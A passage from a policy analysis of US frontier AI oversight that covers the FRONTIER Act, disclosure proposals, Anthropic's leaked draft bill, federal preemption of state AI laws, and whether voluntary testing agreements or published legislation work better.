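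The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. According to Nolan, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". This is a direct criticism of the June order, under which the NSA's director decides what is covered.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Compute thresholds and pre-release tests would not reveal that a company was using an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Anthropic kept the most informative evidence on this subject out of METR's public assessment, so these disclosures would probably have to be confidential to be of much use.

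Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential draft bill in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under the draft, people who evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

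The reply addresses the state laws but not the court test, which seems the more serious problem. To prove that a catastrophe is imminent, officials would need detailed evidence about a model before its release. Making models harder to block therefore makes the government more dependent on early and reliable reports.

### Federal plans to override state laws

The administration has also tried to limit what states can require. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal funding conditional on states having no "onerous" AI laws, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would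 create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. If Congress overrode the state duties before creating a federal one, no American law would require a developer to report a safety incident to any government simply because it builds frontier models. Companies that complain about three sets of state rules would have a better case if they asked for a federal reporting duty to take effect first.

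### Agreements or legislation

Agreements are quicker to set up than rules. The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the review framework, and they were briefing companies three days after the deadline. By contrast, BIS did not finish its rule in the 15 months between Biden's order and its revocation.

Agreements can also produce better evidence. A company has to trust testers before it gives them a model without safeguards, and it may not trust an agency that could fine it for what the tests find. Agreements are also easy to revise. CAISI renegotiated its first two when the government's priorities changed, whereas BIS would have needed a new rule to correct even a badly worded sentence.

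Yet the companies can revise or leave an agreement just as easily. A voluntary scheme works worst for developers that are careless or have something to hide, and those are the ones officials most need to hear from. The June export controls gave companies a strong reason to cooperate, but a threat that officials may not carry out is a poor substitute for a known penalty. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, by contrast, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" cannot govern such an important technology. Both objections come from the lack of a published text.

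The lack of public comment also makes mistakes harder to find. In 2024 outsiders told BIS that its draft was unclear about repeat reports, that an ordinary mailbox was unsafe and that a quarterly calendar would miss some training runs. Only people briefed on the August framework can look for similar mistakes in it. Smaller developers and open-source groups worry that the companies being briefed are shaping rules that will favour closed, "government-approved" models, but they cannot check whether they are right because the framework is secret.

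The government has good reasons to keep the NSA's hacking tests secret, but they don't apply to a general definition of a covered model, the date access begins, or the rules on who may see a submission. BIS published its equivalents of all three without revealing anything about a particular company.

The two approaches also suit different kinds of information. Testing a model takes weeks of cooperation, so an agreement is a sensible basis for it. A notice that a large training run is about to start, or that an agent has broken into someone else's computers, takes only a few lines and requires little trust, but its value depends on every developer sending one, which an agreement cannot guarantee.
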